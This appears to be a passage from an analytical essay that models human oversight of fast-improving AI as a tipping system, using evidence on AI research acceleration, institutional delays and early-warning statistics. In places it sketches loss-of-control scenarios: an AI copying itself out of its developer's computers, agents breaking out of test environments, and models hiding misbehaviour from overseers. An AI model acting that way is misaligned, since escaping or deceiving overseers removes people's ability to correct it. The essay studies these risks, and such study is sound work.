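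Some of the work of oversight probably does grow in proportion to capability. To measure a 40-hour horizon by METR's method, someone has to pay experts to spend 40 hours on each task. Evaluators can avoid this cost by estimating how long tasks take, and Cotra notes that METR already does so more often for its longest tasks, which is one reason its recent results are noisy. The need for review may grow faster than capability, because more AI work means more to check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September. Spending is a poor measure of how much work needs checking, but the human attention available for checking cannot have grown by 62 per cent in a month.

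Other parts of oversight may hardly grow at all. A bank that gives an AI system no access to its payments does not need twice as many controls on them when the system becomes twice as capable. A law that requires developers to test every new model does not need rewriting for each one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that more capable systems might make fewer mistakes than people, which would reduce the need for oversight.

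Chan and colleagues study oversight of AI research and development, and define an *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight that process needs and how much people achieve. This is the shortfall g in the small model, restricted to one activity. They track only changes in need, not its absolute level, which is hard to measure because people who value safety, speed and cost differently will disagree about how much oversight is enough. So on balance need seems to rise with capability, but nobody knows the shape of the curve.

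### Institutional delays measured in doublings

An institution's delay can be measured by how many times AI capability doubles before the institution acts. Under the linear rule for lag, this is the number of doublings per year multiplied by the delay in years.

The European Union's AI Act was due to impose its duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 delayed them to December 2027, and delayed those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. New York's RAISE Act, which covers the developers of the most capable models, takes effect in January 2027, about a year after the governor signed it. In Illinois, audits begin in 2028.

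Private evaluators are quicker. According to Cotra, by early March 2026 models were nearly too capable for METR's time-horizon tasks to measure, and METR published results from a harder set that November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July 2026. METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from these models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research.

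| Delay | Months | Doublings at 7 months each | Doublings at 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU postponement, high-risk uses | 16 | 2.3 | 4 |
| EU postponement, AI in products | 12 | 1.7 | 3 |
| New York, signature to effect | 12 | 1.7 | 3 |
| Illinois, November 2026 to first audits | at least 13 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| METR, outgrown tasks to harder ones | 8.5 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| METR, date of Anthropic's models to published review | 3.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

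After four doublings, an AI that could complete a day's work can complete sixteen days' work. Even the shortest delay in the table, from mid-July to the end of October, was long enough for Anthropic to complete two further training runs, according to the list of its unreleased models in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* By the time the public learned that July's models might have crossed a warning line, those models were no longer the company's best.

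The legal delays are less alarming than they look. The EU's postponed duties mostly concern fairness and safety in particular uses, not the control of frontier models, and its separate duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Laws also don't go out of date as fast as the technology they cover. If Illinois requires audits in 2028, they will cover the models developers have then. But the number of models that nobody has to audit grows during the delay. The table also includes only a selection of known delays, so it leaves out what institutions did on time.

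A more general reason to expect delay is that AI could speed up technology more than it speeds up people and institutions. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI which could replace human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. If the last hundred years had passed ten times faster, they write, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to choose his response to Khrushchev's ultimatum. History would take the same course if people sped up too, but they can't think ten times faster, and elections and court terms follow a calendar. Faster technology therefore has the same effect as slower people, which MacAskill and Moorhouse compare to a century in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

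*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* adds that societies have been able to live with contradictory policies and values because the consequences arrived slowly, often in one place at a time, which left room to adjust. On this view, AI removes time that institutions were relying on without knowing it. The idea is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how fast this is happening.

These arguments support the claim that there is a limit to how fast institutions can adapt. They don't show that the limit is fixed, and MacAskill and Moorhouse are writing about an acceleration much larger than any yet observed.

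### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If AI speeds up AI research, capability could double faster and faster, and the need for oversight would then accelerate even if every doubling required the same amount of it. The most detailed evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which four METR researchers spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and staff. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR allows for a wider range of 1.3 to 3 and attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, a figure it considers very uncertain. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training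 was not the cause.

In the oversight model, an acceleration of this size could be enough to tip the system. Suppose that need had been growing at r = 0.6, with equal steps, which leaves a stable buffer of about 0.63. METR's range includes multipliers of both 1.3 and 1.9. With the first, the rate becomes 0.78 and a buffer of 0.47 remains, so society can cope indefinitely. With the second, the rate becomes 1.14, and the system will tip if the growth continues.

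There are several reasons to doubt the figure. According to Infobae, METR itself warns that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic staff estimated in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence.

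Outsiders cannot resolve the disagreement because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He defended the redactions by saying the details might help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions also prevent people who want to prepare for an acceleration from checking how large it is.

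The estimates have tended to rise. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's documents for two recent models gave speed-ups of at least 1.5 and about 1.7, and that METR reached 1.9 by including the company's unreleased models. Data from public models alone are consistent with a single jump in early 2026 and otherwise unchanged progress. This would explain why Epoch's index, which covers public models, still looks like a straight line. The straight line could also mean that one company has sped up while the industry as a whole has not.

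AI probably speeds up research at Anthropic, since METR closely examined the main alternative explanation and both sides had access to the data. The size of the effect is much less certain, but it is far below the tenfold acceleration that MacAskill and Moorhouse consider.

### Reasons to think institutions can keep up

Most oversight is needed only where people use AI, and firms are adopting it much more slowly than it improves. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, cites Census figures showing that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. At four months per doubling, the time horizon would have quadrupled in the same period. Regulators of hiring or lending therefore have more time than the growth in capability alone would imply. Developers don't have this extra time, because they use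 their strongest models before anyone else does, and the worst incidents of 2026 began in their own tests.

Naam also argues that the time horizon greatly overstates what AI can do in practice. From OpenAI's and Google's internal measurements on real research tasks, he calculates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on the Epoch index are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the usual extrapolations predict.

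This is good evidence that AI is not about to replace researchers, but it is weaker evidence about oversight. Employers want to know what AI does reliably, while supervisors also have to worry about what it does occasionally, since an agent that breaks out of a test environment one time in five is a problem. At lower levels of reliability, progress at OpenAI has been quick. Its agents completed 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, whereas in March they had completed 23 per cent of tasks half as long. The length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months.

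AI could also speed up the institutions. Chan and colleagues list several ways this could happen. If AI writes the routine code, researchers have more time to check it. AI agents leave detailed logs, which make their work easier to audit than a person's. Developers can also monitor agents continuously, which would be impractical and unacceptable with human staff. AI may also help build better oversight tools. If m grew as fast as r, the society in the model would never tip.

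So far, AI seems to help more with the work being overseen than with oversight itself. Developers can train models on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, but much of oversight requires judgement. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts to monitor training runs, which is useful for oversight. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Chan and colleagues expect a similar imbalance in research, because it is harder to tell whether a system has become safer than whether it has become more capable, particularly if it hides its misbehaviour. They also warn that researchers may spend the time they save on making AI more capable. Models may improve at judgement too, but perhaps not before overseers need the help.

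Institutions can also respond quickly after an alarming incident. OpenAI recorded 77 per cent more workweeks on safety and alignment in September 2026 than in January, through both hiring and transfers, and the growth picked up after the July breach. Whether that is enough depends on how the need for safety work grows with capability, which would have doubled twice in those eight months at four months per doubling. OpenAI may well have gained ground if each doubling adds a fixed amount of need, but it fell behind if need is proportional to capability, because need then quadrupled. The 77 per cent also measures effort, not how many problems OpenAI's researchers caught.

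Anthropic also moved quickly. Its chief executive called for outside evaluators inside AI companies in September 2026, and by November the company said it was giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) contrasts these evaluators, who get in only if company policy allows it, with bank examiners, who are strictly independent. Voluntary measures like this one can begin within months, while laws take years, but a company can end them just as quickly. Ending them during a crisis would remove some oversight when it was most needed.

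### A widening gap is not yet a failure

Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki examine the comparison between AI and its overseers most carefully, in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They call the difference between capability and control the *capability–control gap* but warn against putting numbers into it. Subtracting control from capability would require expressing capability as the demands it makes on particular safeguards. Rescaling two unrelated scores to run from 0 to 1 would not make them comparable, and the choice of scale would change how fast the gap seemed to grow.

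A single averaged score can also hide the failure that matters most. A developer's score could rise because it improved its testing, staffing and legal compliance, even if its monitoring of internal agents stayed inadequate. Sienicki and Sienicki would therefore keep separate requirements for each kind of failure.

Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a widening gap does not prove inadequate control, and the oversight model supports this. In the earlier run at r = 0.5, the gap widened and the system still settled into a safe state. A shortfall exactly on the threshold, however, does not widen until the slightest push tips the system. Judging whether a gap is dangerous therefore requires knowing where the threshold is, and Sienicki and Sienicki say explicitly that they do not establish this boundary.

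The term *control lag* describes a separate problem of delay, in which consequential changes to AI systems arrive more often than institutions can assess them and respond. Even repeated lag need not cause a failure, because existing restrictions may already cover the new system, or its developer may wait to deploy it until the safeguards are ready. If developers always waited, the need for oversight could not exceed what institutions could provide, however fast research went. But many of the risks begin before public release, when a company tests a model or uses it to write the company's own code, so developers would have to delay those steps too.

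The third claim remains unproven. The delays in the table show that capability can double several times while an institution acts, but not how many doublings an institution can fall behind and still recover.

### Does falling behind make institutions worse at catching up?

No study seems to have directly tested whether AI capability is outrunning the institutions that oversee it, but there are plausible ways it could. Chan and colleagues suggest that faster progress puts people under time pressure and makes them careless. Companies that automate research may also lose some of the skills and staff they need to check it. Governments in a hurry may pass restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce, then spend years repairing them. Evaluation may be an example of this problem, because building a hard enough test costs more as models advance.

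But Chan and colleagues also point out that faster progress could attract political attention and lead to reform. OpenAI's extra safety work and Anthropic's new evaluators fit that better than erosion. They do not rule out erosion, because institutions in the oversight model can also build at almost full speed for years before they fail, so we would see rapid building now whether society was approaching overload or would always keep up.

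How much this matters depends on the scale. If need grows steadily and institutions never erode, a society that falls behind can recover soon after AI stops advancing, as the earlier run at r = 1.2 showed. If need is proportional to capability, a society could be in serious trouble even if its institutions always build at full speed. Suppose it still has a buffer of 1 when need begins to outgrow institutions, and capability doubles every four months. If AI stopped advancing one year later, institutions would need about 1.4 years to close the gap. If it stopped two years later, they would need about 27 years. This is not tipping in the strict sense, because the institutions have not eroded, but a gap that takes a generation to close might be hard to tell from a lasting loss of control.

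Nobody has measured a critical rate for any institution that oversees AI, or shown that such a rate exists. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics. The most relevant here is a retrospective check of how often AI errors escaped human review, which they rate as the hardest of the oversight metrics for companies to collect. To test for erosion, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers as their backlog grew and see whether they completed fewer sound reviews each month, or completed as many as before but not enough to keep up.

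## How to tell the three routes apart, and how they combine

The three routes need different remedies, so it helps to know which one a story about AI describes. One way to find out is to change a single thing in the story and ask whether people would still lose control.

| Kind of tipping | Conditions reach the same level more slowly | The shock does not come | The change stops at a lower level |
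|---|---|---|---|
| Bifurcation-induced | Still lost | Still lost | Kept |
| Noise-induced | Still lost | Kept | Still lost |
| Rate-induced | Kept | Still lost | Kept, if it stops early enough |

In bifurcation-induced tipping, a system tips however slowly its forcing passes a critical level, as Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin (2021) stress in *Rate-Induced Tipping*. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) defines tipping as bifurcation-induced if it happens in every sufficiently slow version of the change. Noise may make such a loss of control happen earlier, according to *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026), but the loss would happen without it. In pure noise-induced tipping, conditions are constant, so there is no change to slow down or stop.

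Only the question about speed distinguishes a critical level from a critical rate. In the oversight model, a rise in need of less than 2 is harmless at any speed, so stopping early prevents rate-induced tipping too. Showing that control would have survived if AI had stopped advancing in 2026 therefore doesn't show that a critical level exists.

We cannot rerun history, so the answers have to come from a model or an argument. The test is better for classifying explanations of a loss of control than for classifying the events themselves.

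### Four cases

**Gradual disempowerment.** Firms and governments could stop needing people without any shock. Speed also seems to matter little, because a firm that can do without workers has no more reason to treat them well after a thirty-year transition than after a ten-year one. If control would survive at a lower level of reliance on AI, this is bifurcation-induced tipping. But a slower transition might give voters and unions time to act while they still have leverage, so whether speed matters depends on whether they would use that time.

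**A very fast takeoff.** *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, imagines AI taking over AI research and far surpassing people within about a year. In one ending, the leading company keeps racing and loses control. In the other, it slows down, switches to models that are easier to monitor, and reaches superhuman AI somewhat later without losing control. The two endings come close to testing whether slowing down would prevent loss of control, and they suggest that the danger is rate-induced. But the company changes its methods as well as its pace, and a fictional scenario is evidence only of what its authors find plausible. If no method can keep superhuman AI correctable, a slower approach to the same level would also end in loss of control, and the tipping would be bifurcation-induced even though it happened quickly.

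**A single AI breakout.** Suppose an AI system copies itself out of its developer's computers, and the damage overwhelms the institutions that should contain it. Control would have survived without the breakout, which points to noise-induced tipping. But a different breakout might have done the same a month later, so it is better to imagine a world without any breakouts of that kind, not just without this one. A less capable system might have been unable to escape, in which case the level of capability matters too, because it determines how large the shocks can be.

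**Accumulated harms followed by a crisis.** The oversight model can reproduce Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which a cyberattack strikes a society weakened by years of erosion. Suppose erosion has lowered m from 1 to 0.25, so that the buffer and the threshold are both 0.5. A shock of 1.5 then leaves a shortfall of 1, which exceeds the threshold, and control is lost. At m = 1, the same shock leaves a shortfall of 0.5, which institutions can close. At m = 0.6, they could still close the shortfall, but only barely. Neither the shock nor this amount of erosion would have caused the loss of control alone.

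But the eroded society wouldn't have survived for long even without the shock. With ordinary disturbances of σ = 0.6, the escape formula gives it a mean survival time of about 16 model years, compared with about 5,200 at full strength. The erosion mattered more than the shock in this example, because another disturbance would probably have tipped the society within a few decades.

### Is rate-induced tipping a bifurcation in disguise?

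The oversight model itself supplies an objection to the classification. When need grows steadily, the shortfall obeys

dg/dt = g² − (m − r)

This is the equation for slow erosion with m − r in place of m. The controlled state and the threshold merge at r = m and disappear for larger r, which is a fold bifurcation. Tracking g means measuring oversight in a frame that moves with the need, and in that frame rate-induced tipping under steady growth is a bifurcation.

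Ashwin and colleagues anticipated the objection and reply that r does not change over time in such examples. They say the equilibrium persists, while "the ability to track" it bifurcates.

Suppose one society has m = 1 and r = 1.2, and another has m = −0.2 and r = 0. In both, m − r is −0.2, so if they start with the same buffer, their shortfalls follow the same path, and nobody could tell them apart by watching g alone. If AI stops advancing in year 4, when the shortfall is 0.33, institutions in the first society close the gap in about four months. In the second, need had already stopped growing, and the shortfall keeps growing because no stable state exists at any fixed level of need.

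Part of the reply fails if AI accelerates, because r then rises over time. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (Ritchie and Sieber, 2016) describes a gradual rise in the rate as a slow passage through a fold in the moving frame. The rest still holds, because halting AI would still let institutions recover if they had not yet passed the threshold.

The moving frame is also less useful when growth eventually stops. Suppose need rises by 3 in total along an S-shaped curve, with m = 1. The system then tips only if growth peaks at 3 or more a year, three times the critical rate for endless growth. At a slightly lower peak, r rises past the fold at m and then falls back, and institutions still recover. Ritchie and Sieber show that the critical peak falls towards the critical rate for endless growth as the rise becomes longer and gentler.

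### A dispute over the definition

Mathematicians have not settled on a definition of rate-induced tipping. At first they said a system had tipped once it strayed more than a fixed distance from its moving equilibrium. Later they required it to end up somewhere other than the equilibrium it had been following. *Rethinking the Definition of Rate-Induced Tipping* (Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau, 2021) argues that both definitions can count harmless lag as tipping.

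Their simplest example is a system that chases an exponentially growing target:

dx/dt = −(x − e^(rt))

Its solutions settle onto the path e^(rt)/(1 + r). On that path at r = 0.5, x is always two-thirds of the target, and the gap between them grows without limit. The system never approaches its moving equilibrium, so under the later definition it tips at every positive rate. Yet there is no runaway feedback, and every starting point leads to the same path.

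They also analyse an equation that is almost the same as the oversight model. If growth is steady and below the critical rate, the system stays a fixed distance behind its equilibrium forever, so the later definition again counts it as tipped. By that standard, institutions that keep a comfortable buffer at r = 0.01 would already have failed.

Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau propose that a system tips when the path it has been following stops attracting nearby paths as time goes on. By this definition, the oversight model tips at r = m, which is sensible. But the definition also describes tipping as a bifurcation of the path, so it partly supports the moving-frame objection.

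Wieczorek and colleagues instead develop the theory for forcings that eventually settle down, which excludes endless growth. The need for oversight will presumably stop growing one day, but perhaps only after decades, and people would care about a loss of control before then. The theory also covers systems that leave their equilibrium and later return. Such cases were hard to define before, because the system ends in the same place whether or not it has tipped.

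The exponential example could describe AI oversight if the amount of oversight needed were proportional to AI capability. Institutions that always supplied two-thirds of that amount would never tip, but two-thirds might not be enough for people to correct AI systems. In that case, control would be permanently lost even though the ratio stayed steady, and no definition of tipping would cover the loss.

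### Where the borders blur

Fang and colleagues call the three kinds of tipping "causally distinct", but Hastings and colleagues doubt that anyone can draw a strict border between rate-induced and noise-induced tipping. Their example is *red noise*, in which a disturbance in one direction tends to persist. If scandals, court defeats and budget cuts weaken a regulator for five years running, an observer could call this either a streak of bad luck or a trend.

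A single large shock is also hard to assign to one route. In the oversight model, a sudden rise of 2.1 in need tips the system, but the same rise spread evenly over a year does not. A shock is a change that is over before institutions can respond. Alkhayuon, Tyson and Wieczorek (2021), in *Phase tipping*, therefore treat a single shock as a special case of rate-induced tipping. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* puts it in a separate class. If the shock is one of many unpredictable ones, it can also be modelled as noise.

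Alkhayuon and colleagues also show that the outcome can depend on timing. They simulated lynx and snowshoe hares, whose numbers rise and fall in cycles, and abruptly changed the hares' growth conditions from time to time, in a pattern based on climate records. Some drops in those conditions caused extinction only at certain points in the cycle. Attention to AI safety may go through cycles too. If so, one should also ask whether control would have survived the same event a year earlier or later, perhaps before a budget cut instead of just after it.

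The classification is still useful, but these examples show that a label such as "noise-induced" is incomplete unless we also specify how fast the institutions in question can respond.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The oversight model treats the growth of AI as an external forcing with an independent speed. But if AI does part of the research that improves AI, that speed depends on how capable AI already is. Anthropic's models probably speed up the company's research, though by an uncertain amount.

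Suppose that need starts at q = 0 and grows at

r = 0.2 + 0.1q

With m = 1, growth begins at a fifth of the critical rate. It reaches the critical rate after about 16 model years, when q = 8, and the shortfall runs away about five years later. The loss is rate-induced, since a society in which growth stayed at 0.2 would pass q = 8 with a buffer of 0.89. Because of the feedback, however, an observer who compared outcomes with capability might mistake q = 8 for a critical level.

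The question about speed is also harder to ask. With ordinary growth, one can imagine the same AI arriving later. Here each level of capability comes with its own speed, so imagining slower development means imagining a weaker feedback, perhaps because developers limit how much research their AI systems do. That changes how AI develops, as well as when.

Ashwin and colleagues pick out a small part of a large system to study and treat the influence of everything else as an input. If that part is oversight, AI capability is an input, even when it accelerates by itself. Including the developers and their research makes capability part of the state, so there is no longer an outside input whose rate could be critical.

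Treating capability as an input works well only while capability affects oversight much more than oversight affects capability. Suppose overloaded supervisors approve more automated research because they have no time to examine it. The shortfall in oversight would then speed up the growth that causes it. Alarmed governments might instead slow research down. In either case r depends on g. The speed of AI and the weakness of oversight then each partly cause the other, so asking which one led to the loss of control makes little sense. One could still look for a threshold in the combined system, but it would be a boundary in both capability and oversight, which no single critical rate could describe.

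### Growth and shocks together

A rate of growth that institutions could keep up with indefinitely if there were no shocks may be dangerous when shocks occur. With both growth and noise, m − r replaces m in the escape formula. The table uses m = 1 and σ = 0.6.

| Growth in need r | Buffer without noise | Mean escape time (model years) | Chance of escape per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5,200 | 1 in 520 |
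| 0.25 | 0.87 | 450 | 1 in 45 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 61 | 1 in 7 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 16 | about 1 in 2 |

Growth at half the critical rate shrinks the buffer by less than a third but shortens the mean escape time by a factor of about 85, because that time depends exponentially on the height of the barrier.

The estimate becomes less accurate as the barrier falls, and Ritchie and Sieber note that it fails close to the critical rate. The exponent is 7.4 without growth but 2.6 at r = 0.5. An exact calculation for r = 0.5 gives about 70 years instead of 61. This difference matters far less than the uncertainty about σ.

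With noise, the speed at which need rises affects the probability of losing control. Suppose that need rises by 5 units and then stops. If the rise takes ten years (r = 0.5), the chance of losing control within a century is about 15 per cent. If it takes the whole century (r = 0.05), the chance is about 3 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for no rise at all. But if control is lost on the faster path, we can't be certain that the slower path would have prevented it.

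Moderate erosion, moderate growth and ordinary noise can also combine to cause an early loss of control that none of them would be likely to cause alone. If m falls to 0.7 and need grows at 0.2, m − r is again 0.5, so the mean escape time is again about 61 years. Without the erosion it would be about 700 years, without the growth about 290, and without the noise the system would never tip. All three are essential to so early a loss, so there is no good way to single out one as the cause.

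Slyman and Jones (2022), in *Rate and Noise-Induced Tipping Working in Concert*, studied how a rate of change and noise together cause tipping. Their model is the oversight model with m = 1 in different notation, and need rises by 3 along an S-shaped curve. They ran the rise at three-quarters of its critical speed, with noise of σ = 0.15, a quarter of the strength used above. Of 3,000 simulated runs, 193 tipped. None would have tipped at that speed without noise. They estimate that noise alone, with no rise in need, would take more than a trillion time units on average to cause tipping at any of the noise strengths they used.

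They also calculated how much noise an escape requires, by adding up the squares of the pushes along the easiest path. This total is 5.33 when need does not change. It falls to 0.68 when need rises at three-eighths of the critical speed, and to 0.05 at three-quarters. On the easiest path, the buffer reaches zero exactly when half the rise has happened. The noise therefore causes the escape while need is rising, and the same disturbances would probably be harmless before or after.

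*Quantifying combined rate- and noise-induced transitions in a multiscale system* (2026) considers systems with fast and slow parts, which are harder to analyse and may linger for a long time in a temporary condition. Human institutions may resemble these systems more than they resemble a ball in a single valley.

### Fast change can delay a bifurcation or avoid it

Fast change doesn't always make matters worse. A system takes time to leave a stable state that has vanished, and conditions keep changing in the meantime. Suppose that need has stopped growing and m falls steadily through its critical level of 0.

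| Fall in m per year | Time from critical level to runaway (model years) | m at runaway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 23.4 | −0.02 |
| 0.01 | 10.9 | −0.11 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | −0.50 |

When m falls faster, the runaway comes sooner but at a lower value of m. Anyone who judged safety by how far m had fallen without a runaway would therefore be badly misled.

Bonciolini, Ebi and colleagues (2018), in *Experiments and modelling of rate-dependent transition delay in a stochastic subcritical bifurcation*, observed a delay of this kind in a small combustion chamber. When the mixture contains enough fuel, the flame and the sound waves in the chamber amplify each other until the noise exceeds 150 decibels. The researchers raised and lowered the fuel content 100 times, taking four seconds each way. At fuel levels where the chamber could be either quiet or loud, it tended to stay quiet while the fuel content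 was rising and loud while it was falling.

In simulations, a controller then reversed the change as soon as the sound reached a dangerous level. When the fuel content had risen five times as fast, the chamber reached that level sooner and at a richer mixture. It then spent twice as long in the danger zone and released nine times as much energy there. The chamber's bifurcation is a different type from the fold in the oversight model, but the lesson for recovery still applies. If AI oversight erodes quickly, conditions may be far beyond the critical level by the time anyone notices, and people will have to reverse a larger change to restore them.

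A system can also avoid tipping if conditions pass the critical level but return quickly. Suppose that m drops suddenly from 1 to −0.25, perhaps because a government suspends its AI regulator during a war. The shortfall takes about 4.4 years to go from −1 to the old threshold at 1. If the government restores m to 1 within that time, the system recovers. Now suppose that m falls to −0.25 and rises again at only 0.01 a year in each direction. It then spends 50 years below the critical level of zero. The shortfall runs away about 11 years into that period, and control is lost even though m never falls lower than in the fast case.

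Ashwin and colleagues describe this possibility and a stranger one, in which slow change tips a system by bifurcation, fast change tips it by rate, and a range of speeds in between is safe. So the answer to the question about speed can depend on *how much* slower one imagines the change to be.

Rushing works in the example because m returns to 1 afterwards. Anyone who argues that society should likewise rush through the most dangerous stage of AI development, before its institutions wear out, would have to show that conditions after that stage are safe and that the rush itself does not exceed a critical rate. Without an independent reason to expect strong oversight afterwards, moving faster only brings society to the dangerous conditions sooner.

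## Warning signs before each kind of tipping

As a valley gets shallower, the ball in it takes longer to return after each push. Researchers call this *critical slowing down*, and most statistical methods for predicting tipping rely on it. An analyst can detect it from the system's fluctuations, without knowing the system's equation or where the threshold lies. Detection works best when conditions change slowly, and even then it takes a lot of data.

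### Slower recovery before a fold

Suppose that the need for oversight is constant, so r = 0. Small deviations from the controlled state then shrink at a rate of 2√m, while random disturbances keep creating new ones. The balance between the two determines how much the shortfall fluctuates:

variance = σ²/(4√m)

It also determines the *autocorrelation*, which measures how closely the shortfall at one moment resembles the shortfall a time t later:

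autocorrelation = exp(−2√m · t)

As m falls, both rise. The table uses σ = 0.6 and a gap of one month.

| m | Recovery rate per year | Variance | One-month autocorrelation | Mean escape time (model years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 5,200 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.13 | 0.89 | 61 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.92 | 16 |

At m = 1, a small deviation takes about four months to halve. At m = 0.25 it takes about eight.

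The risk of tipping grows much faster than the warning signs: the mean escape time falls by a factor of more than 300 while the variance only doubles. If an analyst measured the shortfall every month during one period with m = 1 and another with m = 0.25, each period would have to last about 36 model years for the rise in variance to exceed twice its standard error, and about 27 for the rise in autocorrelation to do the same. The society would probably tip before the second period ended. Measuring daily would barely improve the estimate of the variance, because each deviation lasts for months and successive measurements would mostly capture the same one.

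The method is more useful when noise is low and the system changes slowly relative to its recovery time. With σ = 0.15, the variance would still double, but at m = 0.25 the society would last millions of years on average, leaving plenty of time to notice the increase.

A rise in variance alone is also ambiguous. If σ rises from 0.6 to 0.85 while m stays at 1, the variance doubles but the autocorrelation doesn't change. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, therefore insist that only a rise in both is evidence of an approaching bifurcation.

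### Why chance gives no trend

In pure noise-induced tipping, the valley keeps its shape, so the ball recovers as quickly just before the run of pushes that tips it as it did years earlier. Ditlevsen and Johnsen showed the difference with two simulations. In the first, they moved a system steadily towards a fold, and variance and autocorrelation rose before it jumped to another state. In the second, they held conditions fixed and used stronger noise. The system eventually jumped by chance, but neither measure rose beforehand.

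Ditlevsen and Johnsen then looked for the signals in a Greenland ice core that records abrupt warmings during the last ice age. The two signals did not both rise significantly before any of the warmings, so they concluded that noise had caused them. A later analysis, *Early-Warning Signals for the onsets of Greenland Interstadials* (2015), also found evidence that the warmings were partly noise-induced. But a signal can also be missing because there are too few data to show it, and Ditlevsen and Johnsen say that a rise in autocorrelation is hard to detect.

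Chance can even produce a false trend, because a ball usually needs a run of pushes in the same direction to escape by chance, and its final climb can look like slow recovery on a chart. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated systems that tipped purely by chance and found that common warning signals gave more false positives than usual. They criticise researchers for testing warning signals only on systems known to have collapsed. An analyst who searched for warning signs in the years before a loss of control over AI, after it had happened, would make the same mistake.

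*No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) accepts that we may never detect purely random transitions in advance. But we might still notice that they have become more likely. In the example above, the rise in σ to 0.85 cuts the mean escape time from 5,200 years to about 130. Rising variance with steady autocorrelation would then indicate that a jump is more likely, but not when it will come.

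### When conditions change quickly

Rate-induced tipping gives the usual warning signals if AI accelerates slowly. In the oversight model, steady growth in need replaces m with m − r, so a slow rise in r from 0 to 0.75 produces the same figures as a fall in m from 1 to 0.25. An observer therefore can't tell from these signals whether institutions are eroding or AI is speeding up.

If r instead jumps from 0 to 1.2 overnight, the earlier record contains no warning, but recovery weakens afterwards. After a year the buffer is down to 0.38 and small deviations shrink at a rate of only 0.76 a year. After 2.6 years the buffer runs out and the deviations stop shrinking. By then an analyst would have only about 30 monthly measurements since the jump, taken while the average was moving.

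Ritchie and Sieber (2015), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, studied a case between these two, using the same equation as the oversight model with m = 1. Need rises by 3 along an S-shaped curve, and its growth peaks at about 2.8 a year, just below the speed that would tip the system without noise. With weak noise, about 36 per cent of runs tip. Autocorrelation has only just begun to rise when need is growing fastest, and variance rises later still. But most runs that tip do so about 1.5 time units after growth peaks, so both signals rise beforehand. By then need has almost stopped growing, and an observer might think the danger is over.

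Both signals would be harder to detect in practice than this result suggests. Ritchie and Sieber calculated them from the full probability distribution, which is like watching an enormous number of societies at once. We have only one society, and would have to estimate both signals from about a year and a half of its history.

Changing a parameter faster also shortens the warning before a bifurcation. In *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, Pavithran and Sujith (2021) blew air through a metre-long duct past an electrically heated mesh. Above a certain heating power, the duct suddenly produces loud, sustained sound. They raised the voltage at different speeds and found that autocorrelation gave a warning well before the sound began, but variance rose only at about the time it began. The warning was shorter when the voltage rose faster, and they conclude that very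 fast changes may leave no time to act. Their sensor took 10,000 readings a second, so the shorter warning was not due to a lack of data.

*Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping* (Ritchie, Kachhara and Ashwin, 2026) proposes a different kind of warning for fast change. The method starts from the threshold as it will be when the forcing ends and calculates backwards to find which present states will end up on the wrong side of it. The warning is the system's distance from the boundary between those states and the rest.

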